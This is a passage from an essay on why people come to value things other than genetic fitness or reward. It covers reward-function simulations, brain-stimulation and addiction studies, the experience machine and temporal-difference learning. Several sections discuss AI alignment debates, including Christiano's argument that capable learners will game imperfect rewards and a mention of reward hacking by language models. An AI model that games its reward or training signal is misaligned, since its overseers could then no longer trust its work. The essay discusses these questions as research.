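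If people were born knowing s, wanting fitness alone would be best. Rayo and Robson reject that assumption as unrealistic. Nobody is born knowing that a couple's immune systems affect the health of their children, though partners with compatible immune systems seem to smell good to each other. They also think it unrealistic for a person to be an automaton with a fixed response to every local situation, because the list of responses would be immense.

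Their theorem says that the following utility function leads to the best possible choices:

U = F + α(x, s)

Here F is fitness, x is what the individual does, and α is an inborn bonus or penalty for doing it, which depends on the ancestral information s but not on the local conditions t. An individual who knows only t and chooses whatever gives the highest expected U will do exactly what someone who knew both s and t would do to maximise fitness. Rayo and Robson also prove that wanting fitness alone almost never achieves this.

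In their simplest example, some ideal amount of an activity exists, and fitness falls with the square of the distance from it. Ancestral experience suggests the amount s, and the individual's own evidence suggests t. Let λ be the ancestral share of the total precision, so that λ is close to 1 when ancestral experience is much more reliable. The best amount is then λs + (1 − λ)t, and a utility function that produces it is

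U = F − [λ/(1 − λ)](x − s)²

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ancestral experience suggests eating 10 units of fat a day, a woman's own impression suggests 4, and λ is 0.75. The best choice given all the evidence is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 8.5 units. Under the formula, she feels discomfort equal to three times the square of the difference between her intake and 10. She balances this against her belief that 4 is ideal and settles on 8.5, without needing to know why eating too little fat feels bad.

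The more reliable ancestral experience is, the more the inborn feeling influences decisions. Rayo and Robson illustrate this with a hiker crossing Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic. Rivers are the greater danger overall, because the hiker has to cross so many, but bears are much more frightening. A strong inborn fear of polar bears does little harm, because people seldom have a good reason to approach one. They often do have a good reason to cross a river, so their own judgement is a better basis for that decision.

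The same approach can explain why people care what others do. If one person acts first, their choice reveals something about their local information. Rayo and Robson show that a second person benefits from an inborn pull towards that choice, and they call this pull "keeping up with the Joneses".

The theorem assumes that higher values of s and t both favour doing more of an activity. It also assumes that each activity has diminishing returns, and that doing more of one never makes another less worthwhile. This last assumption often fails. For example, someone who has just eaten a lot of fish gains less from eating meat. The individual must also be good at working out expected utility, whereas errors in the other model come from poor reasoning. The theorem shows that inborn likings would be useful even to people who reasoned perfectly but lacked their ancestors' information.

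A more important difficulty is that fitness is still in the formula, so both models, taken literally, predict that people want reproductive success as well as other things. Samuelson and Swinkels's agent wants both success and food, and they note that it would do worse if it didn't value success. Rayo and Robson point out that their formula isn't unique. Because fitness depends on what one does and on the circumstances, the same desires can be written without mentioning fitness. Even so, the models are better at explaining why people want food for its own sake than why they have no overriding wish for descendants.

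### Whether a mind could have fitness as its goal

One possible reason people lack a wish for descendants is that no mind could have one. Tooby and Cosmides came close to saying this in 1992, when they wrote that goals such as "maximize your fitness" or "have as many offspring as possible" are "probably impossible to instantiate in any computational system". This is a stronger claim than their other one, that people happen not to have such goals. They acknowledged that Alexander, among others, held a somewhat contrary view.

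Taken literally, the stronger claim is wrong. Biologists regularly think about inclusive fitness, and one of them could adopt it as a personal goal and apply to donate sperm. "Have as many offspring as possible" is an even simpler goal that a young child could understand. Someone who pursued either goal would make many mistakes, but so do people who pursue wealth or world peace.

A better version of the claim is that selection could attach the reward signal only to events that tended to go with fitness, because no sense organ could detect inclusive fitness itself. A taste bud can detect sugar and trigger the signal at once. To detect inclusive fitness, an organ would have to register how many children a person's relatives would have had without that person's help, and some of the births that count come after the person's death. Births can be observed, but a newborn may not survive to have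 children, and a man can't always be sure that the baby is his.

Even a mind that represented fitness as its goal could not easily use fitness to choose its everyday actions. It would need other guides, much as Deep Blue, which was built to win at chess, needed to count pieces.

This partly explains why people don't care about inclusive fitness, a concept nobody had before the 1960s. It doesn't explain why they lack an overriding wish for many grandchildren, since people have presumably long understood what grandchildren are. Samuelson and Swinkels's principle about courtship suggests a reason. If people who liked sex and loved their babies nearly always ended up with families, a further wish for descendants would have changed few of their decisions, so selection for it would have been weak. This is speculative, but it would also explain why lacking that wish matters so much more now that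 people can have sex without having children.

### Searching for the best reward function

Computer simulations can compare a learner that gets reward only for fitness with one that gets reward for other things too. In such a simulation, a reward function is the rule that determines how much reward the learner receives in each situation. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, define the best reward function for a learner as

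r* = arg max E[F(h)], where M ~ P and h ~ ⟨A(r), M⟩

To apply the formula, we give the learner A a candidate reward function r and put the learner in an environment M, drawn at random from a range of environments P. Over its lifetime, the learner learns to get as much reward as it can. The record of that life is h, and F(h) is the fitness the learner achieved. We repeat this many times for each candidate and average the fitness, and r* is the candidate with the highest average.

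The candidate reward functions include some that reward only fitness, so the best candidate can't do worse than those. The simulations are informative because they show how much better the best candidate does and what it rewards.

In the first experiment, the learner moves around a grid of 36 squares divided into four rooms. Two of the four corners each hold a box, and the boxes' positions vary between environments but stay fixed throughout the learner's life. A closed box always contains food. When the learner opens a box, it has one time step to eat before the food escapes. An open box has a 10% chance of closing at each step. Fitness increases only when the learner eats, by one unit per meal.

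Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions. Each assigned a value between −1 and 1 to every combination of the learner's hunger (whether it had just eaten) and the state of the boxes (open, half-open or closed). In one condition, the learner lived for 10,000 steps and food was always available. The best reward function gave 0.7 or 0.3 for having just eaten, depending on the boxes. It also gave 0.1 or 0.2 when the learner was hungry and a box was half-open, although opening a box does not by itself add to fitness.

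In the other condition, the learner lived for 20,000 steps, and the boxes held no food during the first half of its life. The best reward function again favoured opening boxes, by making a hungry learner's penalty smaller when a box was half-open (−0.01 instead of −0.05). The learner spent its early life playing with the boxes, so it already knew how to reach and open them when the food appeared. A learner rewarded only for eating had no reason to practise before then.

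In both conditions, the best reward function led to more meals than any that rewarded only eating. It also led the learner to run back and forth between the two boxes, which usually takes less time than waiting for one box to close. Learners rewarded only for eating tended to stay near a single box. But some reward functions rewarded play too much, so the learner kept both boxes open even more of the time and missed meals.

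In the second experiment, the learner is a bird in a small maze of three corridors, with a worm at the end of one. The bird can't see the worm until it gets there. When it eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird plans its moves using what it has learned about the maze, but it wrongly assumes that only what it can currently observe matters, so it expects to find food again where it has found food before.

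Here the reward was a weighted sum of two terms. One was 1 if the bird had just eaten and 0 otherwise. The other was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place, so it rewarded the bird for doing something it hadn't done recently. Singh and colleagues searched for the best weights and averaged the results over 200 environments, with lives of 10,000 steps:

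| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Average worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.086 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.51 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.70 |

The bird rewarded only for eating ate about one worm in its whole life and then got stuck, doing far worse than a bird that moved at random. The best reward function put most of its weight on novelty, and a bird with this function ate about 376 times as many worms as the bird rewarded only for eating. It had the same mistaken beliefs about where the food was, but the reward for novelty kept it moving through the corridors. It still needed the small weight on eating, because otherwise it would seldom have eaten the worms it found.

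*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009), an earlier version of the work, placed food in one corner of a grid and water in another. Only eating added to fitness, but a thirsty learner couldn't eat. Of 3,240 reward functions, every one that did better than the best one that rewarded only eating also penalized thirst. The best penalty was 0.04, and a much larger one kept the learner drinking when it should have been eating. With enough time, the learner could have worked out that it needed water in order to eat, and then it wouldn't have needed to dislike thirst. But its life was short enough for an inborn dislike to help.

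These results show that rewarding something other than fitness can produce much more fitness than rewarding fitness itself, and that the advantage comes from the learner's limitations. Singh and colleagues say that a simple reward for fitness would have been enough given a long enough life, a stable environment and a good enough method of learning. The results don't show that human curiosity evolved this way, because the simulated worlds were very simple and the researchers chose what the reward functions could depend on. In the maze experiment, they included novelty because they expected it to help.

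Animals seem to have inborn rewards of this kind. Singh and colleagues describe experiments in which hungry rats sometimes chose to explore instead of eating, and endured electric shocks to reach unfamiliar places. Babies start exploring very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to associate exploration with food, and exploration stays rewarding even when no food follows. These findings count against psychologists' earlier view that such curiosity came from that association.

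### Simulations in which rewards evolve

In their experiments, Singh and colleagues calculated each learner's fitness and picked the best reward function themselves. Nobody does this in nature, so *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) simulated a population in which individuals lived, reproduced and died. Each one gained energy by eating and used it by moving and staying alive. Those with more energy were more likely to reproduce and less likely to die. Children inherited their parent's reward function with small random changes, but had to learn how to behave from scratch.

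The reward function had two inherited weights, one for eating food and one for the force of the individual's movements. Both started close to zero. Kanagawa and Doya expected the weight on food to become positive. They expected the weight on movement to become negative and act like tiredness, since moving uses energy. They ran the simulation five times, for 300 to 400 generations each.

The weight on food became positive in nearly all individuals, and was usually above 4 on a scale from −10 to 10. The program didn't specify that food should be rewarding, but individuals who found it rewarding ate more and had more children.

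The weight on movement became slightly negative in three runs, as expected, but strongly positive in the other two, so individuals in those two runs were rewarded for using energy they could have saved. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that rewarding movement helps newborns, which need to explore before they have ever eaten, but wastes energy once they know how to find food. The weights couldn't change with age, so an individual that benefited from this reward when young still had it when older.

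The weights that evolved depended on the environment. When food was very plentiful, the weights on food and movement changed little, probably because individuals survived regardless of what they wanted. When the food supply moved from corner to corner, the weight on movement became mostly negative in all five runs.

In another version, some of the food was poisonous and reduced an individual's energy. In most runs the weight on poison became positive, though smaller than the weight on normal food, even though one would expect a distaste for poison to evolve. The populations still survived. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that selection reliably shapes the most important reward and leaves less important ones free to vary.

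That is a useful correction to the economists' models, which calculate the best possible likings. Selection may never produce them, particularly when a bad liking does little harm, so a strong human desire need not have been the best available guide to having children. The simulation also didn't let individuals inherit a reward for having offspring, so it doesn't show how a wish for children would have fared against a taste for food.

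### Where the argument stops

Selection can attach a liking only to something that the body or brain can detect and that affected reproduction over many generations. Sweetness, relief from thirst, novelty and perhaps other people's approval meet both conditions. A university career doesn't meet the second, because universities are too recent. The argument may explain why a historian enjoys being admired, but it doesn't explain why she would rather finish her book than be admired for something easier.

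In the box experiment, the inborn reward made opening boxes attractive in every environment, and each learner then learned where its own boxes were. The route to a box became valuable because it led to reward. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the learner came to care about the route itself, or would have kept following it after the boxes were gone. People do seem to come to value things like honesty or their work for their own sake, but the models in this section don't explain how.

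The argument also implies, awkwardly, that an overriding wish for descendants should be a greater advantage now than ever before. Samuelson and Swinkels show that an agent who fully understood how the world works would have strictly higher fitness if it wanted only descendants, because its likings for food and sex would only lead it astray. Modern people are far from that ideal, but they know much more than their ancestors about nutrition, disease and conception.

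Most people haven't acquired a wish for as many descendants as possible, but this isn't evidence against the model. Knowing more doesn't change what someone wants. A doctor who knows exactly what sugar does to the body still enjoys cake, and she uses her knowledge of conception to have the two children she wants instead of ten. People have understood reproduction well for only a few generations, so selection has had little time to respond. Rayo and Robson accept that their mechanism may no longer serve fitness now that people have contraception.

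## Whether people pursue reinforcement itself

People might seem likelier to want reinforcement than the spread of their genes, because reinforcement happens inside their own heads. Whether they do depends on what "reinforcement" means. A violinist who practises for a month before a concert might want the reward signal in her brain, the pleasure she feels when the audience claps, or the applause itself, which triggers the signal. She might also want something that can never please her or reinforce anything she does, such as people still playing her late husband's sonata after she dies.

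A violinist may want applause, the pleasure it brings, or the reinforcement signal it triggers. These aims usually go together, so we need cases that separate them. If she cares only about how she feels, a drug that made her falsely believe the hall was full should suit her just as well. If she wants the signal, she should settle for an electrode that triggers it, even if it doesn't feel good. If "pursuing reinforcement" includes pursuing applause, nearly everyone does it and there is no puzzle. If it means pursuing the signal, hardly anyone does so knowingly, since most people have never heard of it. Kokotajlo seems to mean something close to the signal when he writes that pursuing reinforcement "doesn't really happen with humans", except perhaps drug addicts.

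### Turner's argument

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), AI alignment researcher Alex Turner explained why a learner trained by reward need not want reward. Most of the essay concerns AI systems, but its first example is a person eating pizza. Turner calls a learner a "reward optimizer" if it would reliably choose the reward without the pizza over the pizza without the reward. A learner can get a great deal of reward without being a reward optimizer, and the definition doesn't require it to have any concept of reward.

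You go out for pizza with friends and take a bite. The taste sets off the reward signal, and your brain strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, which researchers call credit assignment. You had been thinking that it would be fun to see your friends, that the pizza shop was nearby, and that you should take a bite of the slice in front of you. These thoughts will be more likely to guide you next time. None of them is about reward, so the signal has made you want friends and pizza more without increasing your desire for reward.

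If you had instead been thinking that the pizza would activate your reward circuitry, credit assignment would have strengthened that thought, and you would gradually start acting to get reward. Turner considers this the most direct way to become a reward optimizer, but it works only if the prospect of reward already motivates you.

Turner then argues that a learner can find out how its training works and still not pursue reinforcement. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, and the robot learns to look for rubbish and pick it up. Later it discovers that the button strengthens whatever it has just done, and it considers pressing the button itself. It judges this plan by whether it would get rubbish into bins, because that is what it already cares about. Pressing the button would put no rubbish in a bin and would turn the robot into one that cares about buttons,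 so it decides against it. Turner thinks people usually avoid wireheading, the direct stimulation of their own reward systems, for the same reason. For example, someone who loves dogs doesn't want to stop loving them.

Turner argues that even if training keeps whatever earns the most reward, it won't necessarily produce learners that eventually aim at reward, because it selects just as strongly for wanting anything that always accompanies reward. If a learner gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then wanting reward, wanting the goal and wanting red objects all earn the same reward. Natural selection also shows that selecting for something doesn't always produce creatures that aim at it, since it selected for genetic fitness and people don't aim at that.

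Mathematical proofs show that, under certain conditions, some learning methods eventually find the behaviour that earns the most reward. If the most rewarding thing in the world were cocaine on another continent, a learner that met these conditions would eventually travel there to take it. Turner points out that real life doesn't meet the conditions. One of them is that the learner tries every option, and a person who did that even once would soon die.

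### Christiano's and Gwern's replies

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted that training would select equally for pursuing reward and pursuing what goes with it. He argued that a learner that understands the world well will do better by choosing whatever it expects to bring reward than by trying to complete the task, because real rewards never match the task perfectly. For example, a pupil who studies what the examiner likes will get slightly better marks than one who only studies history. Christiano thinks this advantage is a strong, though not conclusive, reason to expect training to produce learners like the first pupil.

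Turner answered that a learner can influence what it learns from. Suppose a learner has always received 1 unit of reward for a raspberry, and a blueberry at the end of a maze is now worth 100 units. Eating the blueberry would make the learner want blueberries and collect fewer raspberries. If it cares about raspberries and foresees this, it will stay out of the maze, so the 100 units will never change it. Another participant objected that a learner able to foresee the change would also foresee the 100 units and go get them. Who is right depends on whether the learner chooses by predicted reward or by what it already values.

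Christiano also considered people weak evidence, because the human brain does much besides learning from reward. People's fear of death and their desire for their children's success didn't seem to him to come from such learning. Turner said that he wasn't claiming people learn only from reward. That is sensible, but if much of human motivation comes from elsewhere, people's lack of interest in the reward signal is weaker evidence of what reinforcement does by itself.

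The writer Gwern objected that learners can come to track reward even when the method that trained them doesn't. In the online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target*, Gwern gives the example of a choice between two levers, where only the left one gives a reward. A simple neural network with no memory learns to pull left. If the reward moves to the right lever, the network keeps pulling left until many rounds of further training undo the habit. A network that receives a record of its past rewards pulls left perhaps five times after the switch, gets nothing, and changes to the right lever without further training. The same training method produced both networks, but the second has learned to look for reward wherever it currently is.

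Gwern thinks people are like the second network, so Turner's argument doesn't cover them. People model the world and plan, as when they play the board game Go and want to win, whereas Turner later said his argument addressed methods that learn without such a model. Turner replied that a planner may still aim at something that accompanied reward in the past. The game-playing program AlphaZero, for example, looks ahead but scores most positions by a learned estimate, and that estimate might favour capturing pieces. Gwern answered that further search corrects such errors. Go programs that were ahead would give up territory to make victory more certain, because their reward depended only on winning.

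Gwern's example refutes the idea that a learner trained by reward can never track reward, but it doesn't settle what people want. The network receives its past rewards as numbers, whereas a child sees the biscuit and not the activity of her own dopamine neurons. Winning at Go is distinct from the signal it triggers, so a player can want to win without pursuing the signal. People also can't search through their whole lives as a program searches through a game, so they have to rely much more on what they have learned to value.

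In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner withdrew one of his arguments about AI, which assumed that a learner would acquire its main goals before it knew what reward was. Language models read about reward before anyone reinforces them. The argument still seems to work for people, who value their friends and interests long before they learn that the brain has a reward system.

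### Electrodes in the brain

Some animals do choose the signal over what normally triggers it. In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current by pressing a lever. When the electrodes were in certain parts of the brain, the rats pressed the lever again and again. In Olds's later experiments, some pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for a whole day, until they were exhausted.

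In 1965, Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy reported on rats that had one hour a day in which they could press one lever for food and another for brain stimulation. Some with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of the hour on stimulation that they didn't eat enough to live. The time limit mattered, because when Elliot Valenstein and Bernard Beer gave rats food and stimulation around the clock, the rats stimulated themselves a great deal but still ate, slept and kept up their weight.

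A starving rat that keeps choosing the current meets Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, at least in that cage. But the rat knows nothing about reward signals. The current strengthened the lever press that came just before it, so the rat pressed again. Turner's account of credit assignment would predict this, and it is why he recommends keeping the button away from a learner that can't yet foresee what pressing it would do.

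Patients who received brain stimulation could describe how it felt. In 1972 the psychiatrist Robert Heath and his colleague Charles Moan reported on a young man they called B-19, the subject of an unethical experiment that aimed to make him heterosexual. They gave him a button that stimulated his brain. He pressed it 1,200 times in one three-hour session and 1,500 times in another, and protested when the staff disconnected him. He reported pleasure and sexual arousal. An earlier patient of Heath's also pressed his button frantically, but said he felt he was building up to an orgasm that never came, which he sometimes found frustrating.

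In 1986, Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman who had an electrode in her thalamus to treat chronic pain and found that it also produced erotic sensations. She eventually used it all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger that turned the dial. She sometimes begged her family to limit her access to the device. At those times, stimulation was not her only goal, though she soon demanded the device back. There are few such patients, and all of them were ill before the stimulation began. But these cases suggest that stimulation can create a powerful urge whether or not the person enjoys it much.

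### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson have spent decades studying the difference between wanting something and enjoying it. In the 1980s many scientists thought dopamine produced pleasure. Berridge tested this using rats' facial expressions. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do, so an experimenter can estimate how much a rat likes a taste without seeing whether it works to get more.

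Berridge and Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of some rats' brains. These rats stopped seeking food and would have starved beside it if nobody had fed them. Yet when sugar reached their tongues, they licked their lips as much as normal rats. Mice with a mutation that gave them extra dopamine ran faster to a sweet reward, but their faces showed no extra liking for it. When Berridge and Valenstein used electrodes to make rats eat greedily, the rats looked, if anything, as if they liked the food less.

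Wanting and liking can separate in people too. Lowering volunteers' dopamine levels reduced the craving that cocaine caused but left the euphoria about the same. Richard Lamb and colleagues reported in 1991 that former heroin addicts pressed a lever thousands of times for a dose of morphine so low that they rated its effects no differently from those of a placebo. They did not keep working for the placebo, so the morphine was reinforcing the lever pressing without, by their own reports, giving them pleasure.

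Berridge and Robinson's theory of addiction builds on these findings. They propose that repeated drug use makes the dopamine system over-sensitive, particularly to things the addict associates with the drug, such as a syringe or a certain street corner. These cues then provoke intense wanting, even in someone who enjoys the drug less because their body has become used to it. Addicts' desire often grows stronger as their pleasure weakens, whereas it should weaken too if they were simply pursuing pleasure. Many addicts take drugs partly to avoid the pain of withdrawal, but that doesn't easily explain why people relapse months after withdrawal has ended.

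Many people may still start taking drugs for pleasure, and a rat's expression is only indirect evidence of how it feels. But if Berridge and Robinson are even roughly right, a heroin addict is a poor example of someone who pursues pleasure above all else.

An addict is not a perfect example of someone pursuing the signal either. He wants heroin, and would feel cheated if a dealer sold him something else. Animals and people also do not always prefer the most direct route to the signal. Magalie Lenoir and colleagues found in 2007 that 94% of their rats preferred water sweetened with saccharin to an injection of cocaine. James Anthony and colleagues analysed an American survey from the early 1990s and found that about 23% of people who had ever used heroin had become dependent on it. That is a high proportion, but most people who tried one of the most direct chemical routes to reward did not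 organise their lives around it.

### Whether pleasure is all that anyone wants

Psychological hedonism is the view that people ultimately want only their own pleasure and the avoidance of their own pain. On this view, they want food, friends and honesty as means to these ends. If it is true, people's values are much less varied than they look.

Joseph Butler, an English clergyman and philosopher, argued in sermons he published in 1726 that people must want things other than pleasure. He pointed out that we enjoy eating because we are hungry, and enjoy a friend's success because we wanted the friend to succeed. A person who wanted only pleasure could not get any, because no event would satisfy any desire they had.

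Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson reply in *Unto Others* (1998) that the argument doesn't work. Some pleasures, such as an unexpected smell of violets, don't depend on any earlier desire. And even where a desire for food comes before the pleasure of eating, Butler hasn't ruled out that the person wanted food because she expected it to bring pleasure. The order would then be a desire for pleasure, a desire for food, a meal, and pleasure, as a hedonist would expect.

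Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) offers a more direct test. Nozick imagines a machine that could give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life. You would believe you were writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in, and concluded that something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside. Most people asked in studies have also refused. The Niskanen Center's *Choosing the Experience Machine* reports refusal rates of 84% in one study, and 71% and 76% in two experiments from another.

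Status quo bias, the tendency to prefer what one already has, might explain the refusals. De Brigard (2010) tested this in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* by telling students that they had been living in such a machine all along and asking whether they would like to leave. The students had no previous exposure to philosophy, according to the Chronicle of Higher Education. He told one group nothing about their real lives, another that they were prisoners in a maximum-security jail, and another that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

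Weijers (2018) summarises this work and his own in *Experience Machine Experiments*. In a study published in 2014, he asked 82 subjects about a stranger called Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, so that neither was the status quo. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* reports the result. In later surveys, Weijers offered people a permanent place in a machine, and told some of them that all their family and friends had already accepted places in their own machines.

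| Survey | Situation | Share choosing the machine |
|---|---|---|
| De Brigard | Already inside; real life is in prison | 87% |
| De Brigard | Already inside; real life not described | 46% |
| De Brigard | Already inside; real life is as a rich artist | 50% |
| Weijers (2014) | Boris, who has lived half in and half out | 54.5% |
| Weijers (2018) | Own choice; family and friends stay outside | 42% |
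| Weijers (2018) | Own choice; family and friends have all entered machines | 68% |

De Brigard concluded that people's usual refusal to enter the machine is no evidence that they value contact with reality. His groups had only 24 students each, but half of the students offered a rich artist's life in reality chose to stay in the illusion. When he told another group that real life was nothing like the life they knew, 59% chose to stay. Weijers found a similar effect. The machine was about 40 percentage points more popular in a scenario about a stranger named Boris than in Nozick's original scenario. Removing the status quo accounted for only 12 of those points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself for another 12, and removing irrelevant, off-putting details for 16.

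These results count against Nozick's claim about reality without giving hedonism much support. As the philosopher Basil Smith pointed out, leaving a machine also means leaving everyone you know in it, so de Brigard's students may have stayed because they were loyal to people they loved. Weijers's later surveys support this explanation. Acceptance of the machine rose from 42% to 68% when participants imagined that their families and friends had entered machines of their own and would never meet them again. People seem to care a good deal about being with particular people, and less about reality once those people are gone. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), de Brigard mentions users who find meaning in the virtual world Second Life, but they meet other real people there.

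Weijers told participants to ignore the effects on their families and asked what would be best for them personally, or for Boris. A participant could answer that the machine would be best for her and still refuse it because her children need her. The surveys are therefore better evidence of what people think makes a life good for the person living it than of what they would do.

Philosophers who defend Nozick sometimes reply that expert intuitions deserve more weight than those of untrained people, an argument that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* discusses. Giving experts more weight may help us learn what is truly valuable, but it doesn't help us learn what ordinary people want.

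A hedonist can explain even a firm refusal to enter the machine. Sober and Wilson note that the thought of abandoning real life may be so unpleasant at the moment of choosing that someone motivated only by pleasure and pain would refuse, whatever pleasures the machine offered later. A neuroscientist who contributed to *When is reward ever the optimization target* similarly suggests that people do try to maximise reward, but do it badly. On this account, they imagine a few striking outcomes and roughly average how rewarding each seems, so the thought of a grieving family outweighs thousands of pleasant days in the machine.

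That may be a good description of how people decide, but a mother's painful feeling about her grieving family might steer her decision without being what the decision is about. If she mainly wanted to get rid of the feeling, a pill that made her forget her family would work as well as staying with them. Most parents would find that offer horrifying. A determined hedonist can reply that the thought of the pill is painful too, but then it is hard to see what choice could count against the theory.

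Sober and Wilson therefore turn to evolution. A purely hedonistic mother helps her crying baby only if the crying distresses her and she believes that helping will relieve her distress. If either condition fails, the baby suffers. A mother who also wants the baby to be well for its own sake has a second reason to help, so she should be more reliable, and selection should have favoured her. The philosopher Stephen Stich replied that selection could instead have made the hedonistic mother very reliable, for example by giving her an innate belief that helping brings relief. Sober and Wilson's argument makes pure hedonism less likely but doesn't rule it out.

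### Desire as the brain's treatment of something as a reward

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) also connects desire with reinforcement, arguing that to want something is essentially for one's brain to treat it as a reward. Someone who wants something usually also has an inclination to pursue it and feels pleased when she gets it. Most philosophers have thought that desire is essentially the inclination, and hedonists give most weight to the pleasure. Schroeder and the philosopher Nomy Arpaly developed the reward theory in *In Praise of Desire* (2014).

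On their view, desiring an outcome for its own sake consists in the brain using its representation of that outcome to help produce the reward signal. A historian wants her book to be accurate if perceiving or believing that it is accurate raises the signal. She can have this desire without feeling much pleasure, and on a lazy day she may do nothing about it, because pleasure and action are normal effects of the desire and not the desire itself.

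The theory greatly narrows the gap between what people desire and what reinforces them. If honesty reinforces someone directly, then on this view she wants honesty for its own sake, and this is no evidence against the importance of reinforcement. But she wants the outcome that her brain represents, not the reinforcement signal, which her brain may not represent at all. The violinist's wish about her husband's sonata is also consistent with the theory. She will never hear the performances after her death, but when a publisher promises to keep the score in print, she comes to believe that they will happen, and that belief can set off the signal.

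The theory has to exclude things that matter only because they predict reward. The girl who hears the ice-cream van also gets a burst of the signal, but she needn't want chimes for their own sake. In the formula for reward prediction error, an intrinsic desire should contribute to r, the reward itself, while the chime contributes to V(next), the reward she now expects. But dopamine neurons fire in both cases, so a scientist who recorded only the burst couldn't tell which term it came from.

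Critics have also asked about a creature that can act on its wishes but can no longer learn. It seems to want things, though no signal in it strengthens anything. Schroeder can answer that the theory describes what desire is in creatures like us, but that makes it a less general account of desire. The puzzle about human motives only requires an account of creatures like us, but the theory doesn't explain how a brain comes to treat something like accuracy as a reward.

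### Why someone who knows heroin is rewarding may avoid it

Most people believe that heroin would feel extraordinarily good, yet most of them never try to get any. This would need explaining if they were trying to maximise reward.

People don't pursue reinforcement itself partly because believing that something would be rewarding is different from having been reinforced for doing it. A woman who has never taken heroin may know that it would set off an enormous reward signal, but her brain has not yet strengthened any thought or action that leads to taking it. When she imagines taking it, she judges the idea by what she already values. She pictures losing her job and lying to her sister, and feels no desire for the drug. After she had taken it several times, the same idea might attract her strongly.

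She can also foresee that change. People knew long before the discovery of dopamine that indulging a vice strengthens it. If she loves her sister now, she has a reason not to become someone who would steal from her, even if she has no interest in keeping her values fixed for its own sake. Turner's robot has the same kind of reason to leave the button alone.

A reader commenting on Turner's later essay proposed the simpler explanation that taking drugs is a bad way to get reward. Heroin users often lose their health, money and friends, and the drug itself works less well over time. Even someone who wanted the most reward over a lifetime would avoid heroin. The reader also guessed that if people had a reliable way to stimulate their reward systems, many would try it. Another commenter pointed to obesity as a milder example of people seeking reward.

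We can't use ordinary heroin to tell which of these explanations is right, because it threatens both a person's reward and the things she loves. The evidence from American soldiers in Vietnam is ambiguous in the same way. Heroin was cheap and pure there, and the sociologist Lee Robins found that about a fifth of the soldiers became addicted. Only around 5% of those who had been addicted became addicted again in their first year at home, where heroin was harder to get and they had families and jobs to lose.

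A better test would be to offer people a device that gave them intense reward, never lost its effect and didn't harm their health, but made them indifferent to everyone they knew. Someone who always chose the most total reward would accept it, but I expect many parents would refuse.

A father who wants someone to read to his daughter tonight would have reason to refuse the device, even if he knew that after a minute with it he would no longer care whether anyone read to her.

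## How something that predicts reward becomes a goal

People judge a new source of reward by what they already value, so we need to know how they came to value those things. A small girl who admits to breaking a vase might get a hug from her father, who trusts her more for admitting it. Thirty years later she is strictly honest, though nobody hugs her for it. Standard learning theory explains fairly well how honesty became attractive to her as a child, but it explains less well why she still cares about it.

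### Honesty, trust and a hug

Let the hug be worth 1 unit of reward, and suppose that honesty and trust are worth nothing to the girl at first. She goes through the same sequence many times: she tells the truth, her father trusts her, and he hugs her. At each step she corrects her estimate of the situation she has just left:

new V = old V + αδ

Here δ is the reward prediction error, and α is the learning rate, the fraction of the error that she corrects at once. In this example, α is 0.5, the discount γ is 0.9, and nothing of value follows the hug.

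The first time, honesty leads to trust, which is still worth nothing to her, so the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 and honesty stays at 0. The hug then produces an error of 1, and trust rises to 0.5. The second time, trust is worth 0.5, so the error for honesty is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and honesty rises by half of that, to 0.225. The second hug raises trust to 0.75.

| Hugs so far | Value of honesty | Value of trust |
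|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| In the limit | 0.9 | 1 |

Trust ends up worth as much as the hug because the hug comes immediately after it. Honesty comes one step before trust, so its value is discounted once.

The girl can now learn from trust alone, so trust has become a secondary reinforcer. Suppose she returns a neighbour's lost purse, and the neighbour starts to trust her but doesn't hug her. When she sees that the neighbour trusts her, the error is 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, so returning purses is now worth 0.45 to her, although it has never led to a hug.

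Secondary reinforcers work well on animals and people. In 1936 the psychologist John Wolfe reported that chimpanzees would work for poker chips that they could exchange for grapes. *Primary and Secondary Rewards Differentially Modulate Neural Activity Dynamics during Working Memory* found that money improved people's performance on a demanding memory task as much as juice did. But brain activity differed between the two rewards, and the researchers suggested that juice acts fairly directly while money depends on people working out what it means.

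Many human goals are far removed from any primary reward. *Dorsal anterior cingulate-brainstem ensemble as a reinforcement meta-learner* describes a model of several brain regions that had to make three correct choices in a row to get a reward. After training, it made the last choice correctly 98% of the time and the first 77% of the time. The cues between the choices worked as rewards because the model learned to raise its own dopamine level when it had to act. When it only received a series of cues, the dopamine response faded over the steps.

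### When a valued thing is a goal

Trust becomes a goal for the girl when she can imagine it in advance and look for ways to get it, including ways she has never tried, such as offering to look after the neighbour's cat. A high value alone isn't enough, because she might just feel pleased whenever someone trusts her and repeat whatever she did just before.

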